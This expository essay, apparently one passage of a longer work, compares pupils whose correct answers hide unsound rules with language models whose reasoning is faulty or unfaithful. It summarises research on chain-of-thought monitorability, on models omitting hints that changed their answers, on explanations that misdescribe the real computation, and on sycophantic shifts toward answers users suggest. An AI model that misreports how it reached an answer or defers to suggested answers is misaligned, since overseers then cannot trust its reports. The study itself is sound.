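Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes a twelve-year-old in an American sixth-grade class that used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils worked alone through exercises and tests, and moved on once they scored at least 80 percent. An aide checked their answers against a key, which had one answer for each question, and gave the work straight back to them. The teacher heard about a difficulty only if the pupil brought it to her.

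Benny had used IPI since second grade. He was one of a few pupils who had completed more units than the rest of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. Erlwanger was visiting to help pupils who needed remedial work, so Benny wasn't an obvious choice, but he was willing to talk.

When Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, he wrote 1.2. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers, 2 + 10 = 12, and then put in a decimal point. By the same rule, 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 were all 1.5, and it didn't bother him that different fractions came out the same. When converting decimals to fractions, he thought .5 could be 3/2, 2/3, 1/4 or any other fraction whose two numbers add up to 5.

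For sums with decimals, he ignored the decimal points, calculated with whole numbers, and then placed the point in the answer by counting the decimal places in the question.

| Problem | Ignoring the points | Decimal places in the question | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × .4 | 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .7 × .5 | 35 | 2 | .35 | .35 |
| .3 + .4 | 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| 2 + .8 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
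| 7.48 − 7 | 741 | 2 | 7.41 | .48 |

Counting decimal places works for multiplication because .4 is 4/10, so 8 × .4 is 32/10, and tenths multiplied by tenths are hundredths. It fails for addition because tenths added to tenths are still tenths, so .3 + .4 is 7/10. Benny's habit therefore gives the wrong answer to every decimal addition, unless one of the numbers is zero, but the right answer to every decimal multiplication, so he could get full marks on a whole page of multiplications.

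It's debatable whether 8 × .4 = 3.2 counts as a false positive. Schools teach the procedure Benny used, and a marker who saw the working should accept it. But Benny's only reason for using it was that the question had points in it, so the answer must have as many digits after the point. That reason is unsound because it applies equally to .3 + .4, where it gives the wrong answer.

Some of the exercises also required very little. In one set, the first answer was given in dotted numerals. Benny traced over it and then worked quickly through the others. A pupil can turn 6 24/100 into 6.24 by copying the digits, without knowing what a hundredth is.

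When he scored below 80 percent, Benny looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. His complaint about the key was reasonable, since he knew that 2/4 equals 1/2 and that the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. From this he concluded that his other wrong answers were also correct but in the wrong form. He thought that 2 + .8 = 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 = 2 8/10 gave the same answer, first as a decimal and then as a fraction. So when an answer was marked wrong, he looked for another way to write it and had no reason to doubt the rule that produced it. When Erlwanger suggested that this was like a game, Benny agreed and called it "a wild goose chase".

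IPI's tests were a classroom form of outcome supervision. The marking changed Benny's answers but not his rules. Erlwanger doesn't report scores for each question, so nobody can tell how much of Benny's 80 percent came from rules that worked and how much came from altered answers.

Erlwanger met with Benny twice a week for eight weeks, in 45-minute sessions, first exploring what he thought and then teaching him decimals and fractions with an emphasis on understanding. In another interview five weeks later, Benny now correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9 and 8/100 to .08. He said 4/11 couldn't be converted because "You can only work with 10", which is wrong but much better than his earlier answer of 1.5. He still thought .3 + .4 was .07, although he correctly said that 3/10 + 4/10 was .7. He explained the difference by saying that the second sum had no decimals in it. He also still added 2/1 and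 1/2 by adding the tops and the bottoms, which gave 3/3, or 1.

A measurement unsettled Benny more than the marking had. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm. His written rule gave 30.30. He could see that this wasn't another way of writing 303.0, and he was trying to find an explanation.

A single case shows that a pupil can do well on a programme like IPI with rules like these, but not how common such pupils are. It also can't show that IPI was the cause, because Erlwanger had no comparable pupil from an ordinary class. He blames the programme's reliance on right answers and solitary work, which is plausible, but he also says that researchers should study pupils of other backgrounds and abilities. The 1973 article has no methods section, so readers can't tell how he chose the excerpts.

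Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cite Erlwanger's study of Benny, with 311 separate uses. About a quarter of these uses support the claim that correct answers don't imply understanding, and 36 percent support a broader claim that pupils form their own ideas of what mathematics is. Another 13 percent are criticisms of programmes like IPI. Leatham and Winiecke think the study deserves its influence, but they found citations that get details wrong or generalise further than Erlwanger did.

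### Working back from the errors

Erlwanger found Benny's rules by talking to him, which takes hours for each pupil. A teacher who has some idea of what rules to look for can also work backwards from written answers. In 1988, the mathematics educator Larry Sowder listed seven strategies that pupils use to choose an operation. The table applies them to the problem that asks how many crayons go in each box when Toni puts 24 crayons equally into 2 boxes.

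| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the operation the class did last, or a favourite one | 12, in a week on division |
| Guess the operation | 12, one time in four |
| Let the size of the numbers decide | 12, if a large number and a small one suggest division |
| Try every operation and keep the most reasonable answer | 12 or 22, out of 26, 22, 48 and 12 |
| Look for a keyword | 12 from "equally", or 48 from "each" |
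| Decide if the answer should be bigger or smaller, then try the two operations that fit | 12 or 22 |
| Choose the operation whose meaning fits the story | 12 |

All seven strategies can give the answer 12, but only the last requires a situation model. The pupil in Grenoble who divided the number of sheep by the number of dogs to get the shepherd's age was using the fourth strategy.

To detect the bigger-or-smaller strategy, a teacher needs a problem in which multiplying makes a number smaller. Suppose cheese costs 8 euro a kilogram and the question is the price of .4 kilograms. The answer is 8 × .4 = 3.2 euro, a calculation that Benny would get right. A pupil who uses this strategy expects, correctly, a price below 8 euro and so rules out multiplication. Subtracting gives 7.6 and dividing gives 20, so the pupil answers 7.6. That answer suggests the pupil used the bigger-or-smaller strategy,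 because few other strategies would lead to it.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, automated the diagnosis of calculation errors. They wanted a system that could explain a pupil's mistakes as well as record them. Their program, BUGGY, represents a skill such as subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference between two digits or borrowing from the next column. Replacing one procedure with a faulty version, which they called a bug, makes the network produce the answers a pupil with that bug would write. Diagnosis means searching for the bug, or combination of bugs, whose answers match the pupil's across a whole test.

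The best-known subtraction bug is always taking the smaller digit from the larger, which gives 63 − 29 = 46. Ben-Zeev, a psychologist, uses it to illustrate how pupils invent a procedure when they reach a problem they can't do. A University of Melbourne guide for teachers describes a pupil, Pepu, who writes 0 whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one. The guide calls this reasonable, since someone who tries to take 8 objects from 4 ends up with none. Other pupils borrow correctly but copy the bottom digit when the top digit is 0.

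| Problem | Correct method | Smaller digit from larger | Write 0 if the top digit is too small | Copy the bottom digit under a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 60 − 25 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 40 | 34 |

The problem 68 − 25 cannot distinguish the four methods because they all give 43. With 60 − 25, a teacher can see that something is wrong, but an answer of 45 fits two bugs that need different lessons. The problem 63 − 29 separates them. A good diagnostic test therefore needs, for every pair of rules a pupil might plausibly have, at least one problem on which they give different answers. An ordinary test doesn't have to meet this requirement. If only two of its ten questions involve borrowing, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger scores 80 percent, enough to pass in Benny's programme.

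Predicting a child's next answer is a good way to check a diagnosis of the child's errors. Stanford University has a training exercise for teachers called a bug hunt, in which they study a child's wrong answers and then predict the child's answer to a new problem before seeing it. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will get 243 for 206 − 49, while a child who was careless could write anything.

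BUGGY could explain errors only as combinations of bugs that somebody had specified beforehand, as Brown and VanLehn acknowledged after using it and its successor on the work of thousands of pupils. By 1981 there was a list of 110 basic subtraction errors, which allows for 5,995 possible pairs. With so many candidates, a pupil's answers on a short test will often match several by accident, and careless slips make the diagnosis harder.

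Benny's habit of changing answers that didn't match the key would also have made it hard to work back from his errors to his rule. Anybody who saw only the corrected papers would have been trying to infer the rule from answers it hadn't produced.

### Six kinds of false positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for unsound reasoning behind the correct answers of a language model trained much as IPI taught Benny. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by outcome supervision and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways faulty reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students checked every solution, except those to a handful of problems they discarded, and the final list has six categories.

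| Category | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0, when it turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that a true rule holds for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after several confused lines that don't lead to it | 21 |
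| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The form in which a question asks for its answer can make a wrong calculation look correct. In one case, the correct probability was 7/22 and the model calculated 9/20, but the question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

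In a longer example, each round reflects a point in the *x*-axis, shifts it up by 2, and then reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model tried to work backwards but counted each stage as a whole round, so it undid only six stages, or two rounds, and answered (−7, −1). This is correct because two rounds always return a point to where it was, so any even number of rounds does too, but the model's solution doesn't mention this. As with 63 − 29, a small change to the numbers exposes the wrong rule. If the question had specified four rounds, the right answer would still be (−7, −1), but the same method would have given (−7, 3).

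Other flaws on the list are much less serious. Mang and colleagues give a second solution to the moving-point problem, from a model they trained differently. The model correctly worked out that two rounds cancel, got the right answer, and then miscalculated one point while checking that answer. They count this solution as a false positive too, under outcome irrelevance, although the slip is harmless. Neglected preconditions, the largest category, also includes some omissions that matter in a proof but that few people would worry about when a question asks only for a number.

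Human markers reviewed 403 of the model's solutions with correct answers and classed 152, or 38 percent, as false positives. Other researchers, using different standards, report higher figures. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three small models and found it flawed in 44 to 63 percent of their correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The model with the most flaws may simply have written longer solutions, with more places to go wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 got the final answer right, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 percent of the time, and for three other models the figure was zero. Olympiad marking requires a complete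 proof, so part of that gap comes from marking answers to short-answer questions as proofs.

Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 problems they had chosen for being treacherous. Their small model had answered each problem correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through unsound reasoning. Each stronger model attempted each problem once, and people marked the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Of these, false positives |
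|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The researchers selected problems that have a tempting wrong route to the right answer, so these percentages don't measure how the models do on mathematics in general. They are also imprecise, since with 4 cases out of 29, GPT-5's rate on problems like these could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 30 percent. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because its solutions were so brief that the markers couldn't always judge the reasoning, just as they couldn't if a pupil wrote only "8 + 3 = 11".

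Some of the failures resemble those of students in exams. One problem asks for the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row of a number triangle. Gemini and Claude worked out early rows, found that row 21 ended in the same digit as row 1, and assumed that the pattern repeated. The pattern does repeat, but they didn't prove it. A contestant short of time would very likely make the same assumption, and it would be reasonable to do so. On a problem about two rectangles, all the models overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. This is a real gap because another order might have changed the answer.

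### Where a Miracle Step comes from

Mang and colleagues were most interested in the Miracle Step category. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation and solves it to get *x* = −827, then writes *x* = 73 on the next line. The answer 73 is correct, but it can't have come from the equation.

They therefore tested whether the model could produce answers without any working. They had it give only a final answer, and listed its 64 leading candidates with a search method that keeps the most probable continuations. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the collection. It was among them for 83 percent of the problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, and for 63 percent of those where it had produced another kind of false positive.

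Random guessing doesn't explain the result, even with 64 candidates. Answers in the AIME, one of the competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4 percent of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of the answers because the problems and their solutions were in its pre-training data. It could then produce the memorised answer when a derivation broke down. They also argue against other explanations. The problems aren't easy, since the model usually fails them even with written reasoning. The range of possible answers is wide, and in one collection it includes formulas and functions, yet the correct answer turned up about as often there as elsewhere.

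The paper's examples leave more room for educated guessing than it allows. In one AIME problem, two players take tokens from a pile, and the solver has to count the pile sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can win. The answer is 809, about two fifths of 2,024. The model's candidates included exactly a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024 (1,012, 506 and 1,518) and about one third and two thirds (675 and 1,350). A model that tries simple fractions of the largest number in the question will soon reach 809, even if it has never seen the problem. It would be using something like Sowder's third strategy, in which the solver chooses what to do by looking at the numbers. Some of the candidates are above 999 and so can't be AIME answers, which would be odd if the model were remembering the AIME.

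The comparison between 83 and 63 percent is also weak evidence of memorisation. Only 21 solutions had Miracle Steps, so if the probe covered just those, the difference comes to about four solutions. An answer that is easy to guess would raise both the probe's success and the number of Miracle Steps without any memorisation. Mang and colleagues concede that the link with memorisation is a correlation. Running the probe on competition problems written after the model's training would help to settle whether memorisation is the cause, because the model could not remember those answers but could still guess from the numbers as well as before.

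The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the model often has some way to reach the right answer that doesn't depend on the steps it writes. This matters as much for training, because rewarding only the answer strengthens that route along with sound reasoning.

### Rewarding the solution

Mang and colleagues then replaced the reward. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a 10-point marking scheme, with criteria such as checking that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it, or giving a reason for each step. The scheme had to be fair to any valid method, including unusual ones. Gemini scored sample solutions against these schemes, and the researchers trained a second small model, the rubric reward model, to reproduce Gemini's scores. This model supplied the reward while they trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems.

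Take two solutions with the same correct answer, one containing a Miracle Step and scoring 3 out of 10, the other sound and scoring 9. Outcome supervision gives both a reward of 1, so by the formula from the apple example, neither gets a push. With rewards of 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the pushes are −1 and +1. (Mang and colleagues used a different training algorithm, but it favours the higher reward in the same way.)

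The rubric model detected false positives better than two other methods, as measured by F1. This score combines the share of false positives a method finds with the share of the solutions it flags that are false positives, and a perfect detector scores 1. The rubric model scored 0.69, a model given only a list of the six categories scored 0.55, and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, scored 0.38. Even so, 17.6 percent of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks were false positives.

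On the 2024 AIME problems, the researchers measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini judged sound. The rate rose from 26.7 percent with the outcome reward to 62.6 percent with the rubric reward. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attributed to longer solutions with more room for small mistakes.

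Gemini wrote the marking schemes, produced the scores that the reward model learned from, and judged the results. Mang and colleagues admit that they can't separate the benefit of using rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model. The 71 percent also comes from a count that excludes solutions to which Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct those, so the count would leave out any Miracle Step that Gemini failed to notice.

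Gemini, used as the judge, caught 295 of the 304 false positives that people had identified in solutions from the two models. It also flagged 93 solutions that the human markers had accepted, so nearly a quarter of its flags were mistaken. Mang and colleagues say it made very few spurious accusations, but their own figures contradict this. Gemini was about equally strict with both models, so its strictness shouldn't have favoured either of them much.

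The improvement looks smaller when humans mark the solutions. With four attempts per problem, the outcome-trained model produced 251 sound solutions and 152 false positives (correct answers with faulty reasoning), while the rubric-trained model produced 304 and 153. The share of correct answers that were false positives fell from 38 to 33 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Rubric training made the model better at mathematics and probably made its remaining errors less serious, but it did not reduce the number of false positives.

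## Whether an explanation shows how the answer was reached

A marker can check every line of a solution, find no errors, and still not know how the solver got the answer. An explanation is correct if what it states is true and supports the answer, convincing if the reader accepts it, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer.

Suppose Alice has 8 apples, Bob has 3 more than Alice, and a pupil writes 11 because "more means add". If the teacher wants an explanation, the pupil could offer any of these:

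| Explanation | Correct | Convincing | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It says more, so I added." | No | No | Yes |
| "11 − 3 = 8." | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| "Alice comes first, and the first person always has the smaller pile." | No | To a classmate, perhaps | No |

The second explanation is a valid check, since 3 fewer than 11 is 8, but a teacher who expects an addition may not see the point of it.

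For much of mathematics, a correct explanation is enough, and a proof can leave out how its author thought of it. An explanation needs to be faithful to how the answer was reached when somebody wants to predict what the solver will do next. A pupil who adds whenever a problem says "more" will go wrong if the problem says that Alice has 3 more than Bob, gives Alice's number and asks for Bob's. The explanation "It says more, so I added" is bad mathematics, but it gives the clearest warning of this mistake.

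### The clinical interview

Psychologists can get past a child's first explanation with what the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1929), in *The Child's Conception of the World*, called the clinical method, which he borrowed from psychiatrists. He wanted to know what children believe about things like the sun and the wind. He distrusted fixed questionnaires because a question like "What makes the sun move?" suggests that something does, and a child who has never wondered about it may invent a cause. Watching children without questioning them didn't work either, because they rarely mention beliefs that seem obvious to them. So Piaget let the child talk, formed a guess about what lay behind the answer, and chose the next question to test the guess. He thought interviewers needed at least a year of daily practice, partly because it is hard not to talk too much.

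Herbert Ginsburg's *Math Thinking Conversations* gives teachers of young children a version that takes a few minutes. With the apple problem, the teacher might begin by asking "How did you do that?", which doesn't suggest any method. If the pupil replies "I added", that doesn't show why, so the teacher has to follow up, perhaps with "How did you know to add?" If the pupil then says that Bob has the bigger pile, the teacher could ask for a drawing. If the pupil says "because it says more", the teacher has found a rule to test. Ginsburg asks teachers not to correct anything at this stage, or even to frown.

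The teacher can then challenge the answer with a counter-suggestion, such as "Somebody else told me it's 5. What do you think?" According to Ginsburg, a child who really understands will keep the answer and even explain it, while one whose understanding is superficial may well accept the wrong answer. Ginsburg and Opper (1988), in *The Years 2 through 11*, describe how Piaget regularly used counter-suggestions in his later work and gave children objects to handle so that less depended on their vocabulary.

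A counter-suggestion tests how firmly a pupil holds a belief, not whether the pupil understands. When Piaget asked young children how the sun began, they all told him that men had made it, and they held to this when he suggested otherwise. A pupil who is certain that "more means add" could defend 11 as stubbornly as one who has pictured the piles, and a shy pupil who understands could give way to an adult. Piaget also met children who made up answers for fun, which he called romancing, and contradicting them only made them invent more.

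He was most interested in answers the child had already thought out and answers the child reasoned out on the spot without prompting. An answer reasoned out on the spot can be sincere without being faithful. A pupil who has never asked why "more" led to adding might think about the piles for the first time when the teacher asks, and give an excellent explanation.

The teacher can check an explanation by setting a new problem for which it predicts an answer. For example, the teacher could change the apple problem to "Alice has 3 more than Bob", so that matching the word and comparing the piles give different answers. Piaget did something similar when he dropped a stone into a glass of water and asked why the level rose. Children under 9 said it was because the stone was heavy. If they really thought this way, they should expect a small heavy object to raise the water more than a big light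 one. Piaget reports that in the rest of the experiment they did consider only weight and not volume.

Ginsburg also suggests asking "How could you prove it to me?" when a child can't describe a method. A child who remembers that two and two is four might prove it with blocks. That's good evidence that the child understands addition, but the child didn't use blocks to get the answer.

### Thinking aloud and asking afterwards

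A solver who is asked "How did you do that?" gives a report after the event. In the think-aloud method, the solver says whatever comes to mind while still working. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out when psychologists can trust either kind of report. In their account, short-term memory holds the small amount of information a person is attending to, and people can report that information at the time and usually for a short while afterwards. When asked about something they never attended to, people infer a likely answer instead of remembering one.

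In a 1977 review, Nisbett and Wilson found that people often can't say what influenced their behaviour, and do no better at it than outside observers. Ericsson and Simon replied that the experiments in the review had mostly used questions that participants couldn't answer from memory. Some questions came too long after the event. Others were about why participants had behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison they had never made. People were far more accurate when they reported a specific decision at the time. In one card-sorting study, people said where they would put each card, and they put it somewhere else in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

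Practice makes a mental process automatic, so fewer of its steps pass through short-term memory. The keyword rules that pupils have used most may therefore be the hardest for a teacher to hear when pupils think aloud. The wording of a question matters too. A pupil can say yes to "Did you picture the piles?" without remembering anything, but a pupil who mentions unprompted that Bob's pile is bigger probably did think about it. Pressing a pupil for an explanation can produce a wrong one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a description that didn't fit the patterns.

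They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a think-aloud record "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a pupil never mentions the word "more", the teacher still can't rule out that it influenced the answer.

Thinking aloud can also change the thinking. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, either silently or while reporting their thoughts. When they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, because talking competes with remembering the partial sums. But when they had to pick the better of two gambles, thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 points, which the theory doesn't predict. Accuracy on the other two tasks, anagrams and visual patterns, didn't change significantly.

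On all four tasks, the reports that students gave immediately after solving a problem left out a substantial amount or included thoughts that hadn't occurred, at least when Russo and colleagues used the think-aloud reports as the standard. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports during a decision revealed more of the steps than reports afterwards. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check each use of verbal reports against other evidence and not rely on a theory to guarantee that the reports are valid.

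### A shortcut that children didn't report

Solution times can provide that other evidence, as eye movements did in the research on keywords. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes a 1998 study in which Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern used solution times to identify children who gave a wrong account of a correct method. Siegler and Stern gave German second-graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 to 18 and then subtract it, or notice that the two fives cancel and just say 18.

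After each problem, the researchers asked the child how they had solved it. They also timed the answer and checked a video for signs of calculating, such as counting on fingers. If a child took at least 8 seconds, showed signs of calculating and described adding and subtracting, the researchers accepted the report. If a child answered within 4 seconds, showed no such signs and said they hadn't calculated, the researchers counted it as the shortcut. They were most interested in cases where a child answered within 4 seconds with no sign of calculating but claimed to have added and subtracted. They called this the unconscious shortcut, because the child had answered too fast to have done the sums.

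Of the 39 children, 31 didn't use the shortcut in the first weekly session, and the researchers followed those 31 for seven more weeks. Almost 90 percent of them used the shortcut without reporting it before they first reported it. Average answer time fell suddenly, from 12 seconds just before a child's first unreported shortcut to under 3 seconds on that problem. Children who got only cancelling problems in four of the sessions used the shortcut without reporting it 80 percent of the time on the three problems before they first reported it, compared with 9 percent of the time over the whole experiment.

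The children's explanations were correct and convincing, since adding 5 to 18 and then subtracting it does give 18, but they weren't faithful to how the children had reached the answer. Lack of vocabulary can't be the reason, because the same children described the shortcut a few problems later. Siegler thinks that children can't report a new strategy at first. In his computer simulation, a strategy becomes reportable only when the number of times it has been used, multiplied by the average time each use takes, passes a threshold, so a very quick method can go unreported for a while.

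Some of the children may have known what they were doing and said "I added" because that's what one does in arithmetic. The times show that the reports were wrong, but not whether the children knew it. Either way, a teacher trying to find out how a pupil got an answer has the same problem.

The group that practised only on cancelling problems discovered the shortcut sooner. In the last session, these children were more likely to use it, both on problems where it works and on problems where it doesn't, such as 18 + 5 + 5. A worksheet on a single operation gives children the same kind of practice with a keyword rule.

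### How one model added 36 and 59

Researchers can study which method a language model used by examining its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, does sums such as 36 + 59. Timing a language model's answers would not reveal the method, because the network does about the same amount of calculation for each token.

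Researchers built a second network that approximately reproduces a language model's internal activity using parts called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". They then traced how these features influenced one another on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table to get a final digit of 5 from 6 plus 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

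The model had to give its answer in one word, so it couldn't write any steps first. It answered 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the explanation would convince a teacher. The researchers found no carrying in the model's computation, although the part about 6 and 9 was close to what the model did.

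They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and the model can give a plausible explanation by reproducing those, however it computes the sum. The children in Siegler and Stern's study also described the standard method when they had used a different one, though within a few problems they started describing the method they had used.

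The tracing is indirect evidence because it describes the substitute network, not the model itself. To check it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside the model and watched the output. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model completed a journal citation with the year 1995. The model could work out that year by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the 6 plus 9 feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

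Even so, this example covers one type of sum in one model from October 2024. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose to present the successes. The example shows that a model's explanation can be unfaithful when nothing else is wrong with it, but not how often that happens.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To measure how often, researchers plant a reason for the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their test and repeats it on other models. The researchers put a multiple-choice question to a model with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, while others involved a visual pattern, the way a program would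 grade the answer, or information that the model shouldn't have used. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it:

mention rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that the hint changed).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so detail did not indicate that an explanation was faithful. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models use the hints more, the models mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

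Young tested 12 models with public weights, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hint changed 10,276 of the 35,856 answers to questions with hints, or about 29 percent. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all models, it was 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to the tendency to agree.

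These percentages depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the tendency to agree, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between 39.7 and 89.9 percent is too large for the choice of method to explain, but it would be unwise to rank models a few points apart or to compare Young's rates directly with Chen and colleagues'.

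Young also searched for telltale words and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers that followed. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the chain of thought. A word search also has the same weakness as a keyword rule, because it counts a response that says "I'll ignore the hint" even if the model then follows the hint. But the comparison shows that anyone who reads only the final answers will miss most of the mentions.

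Other researchers look for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, without planting anything in them. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time, so at least one of the arguments had to be wrong. A single contradiction could be a slip, but if a model keeps answering yes to both versions, something other than the arguments is probably producing the answers. The researchers also found models correcting earlier errors without comment and using illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition.

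### When leaving something out is harmless

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Treating every omission as unfaithful assumes that everything the network does could be written out as a neat series of steps. No pupil's written working captures all of their thinking that way either, and Duncker wouldn't have expected it to.

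*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests a reason for the omissions. The sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach the answer, and writing "the hint suggests B" may not. On this view, the hint nudges the reasoning towards B as the model writes it, rather than the model picking B first and then inventing a justification. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young summarises, fits this fairly well. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, which gives the model a reason to mention it, while a helpful one just makes the right step more likely.

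A pupil who can't decide whether Bob has 5 apples or 11 might see 11 on a neighbour's sheet and then find a sound argument for 11. The pupil did use the argument, and it is still sound if the pupil's explanation leaves out the neighbour. But a teacher who wants to know how the pupil will do alone needs to be told about the neighbour's sheet. The hint tests count only cases where the hint changed the model's answer, so the hints that models left out of their explanations were never trivial. Whether leaving them out was harmless depends on what the reader wants the explanation for.

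METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its own experiments that a chain of thought might contain enough for developers to monitor a model in practice (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks with a lot to remember or plan. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy the letter B from a hint, so the written reasoning is probably least informative in cases with multiple-choice hints. On a problem with twelve steps, the model may have to write down more of its work.

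Young describes an earlier study by Lanham and colleagues, who tested how much Claude models depend on their written reasoning by cutting their chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part they changed. The models' dependence on their reasoning varied a lot from task to task.

### Asking a model again

Asking a pupil how they got 11 can work because, a few seconds after writing it, the pupil may still remember the piles or the word "more". When a user asks a language model the same question, the network generates a new text from the conversation so far, which contains the problem and the answer but not the calculation in between. The network can carry forward some of its earlier intermediate results, so a faithful reply is possible. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition, it gave the explanation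 a person would usually give.

Counter-suggestions are also harder to interpret. Young cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers the user suggested. A model that changes 11 to 5 when the user proposes it may only be agreeing, like the children whose suggested answers Piaget threw out. However, a child remembers the suggestion, while a researcher can start a new conversation with a model as often as necessary. The researcher can ask the same question a hundred times with the suggestion and a hundred times without it, and count how often the answer changes.

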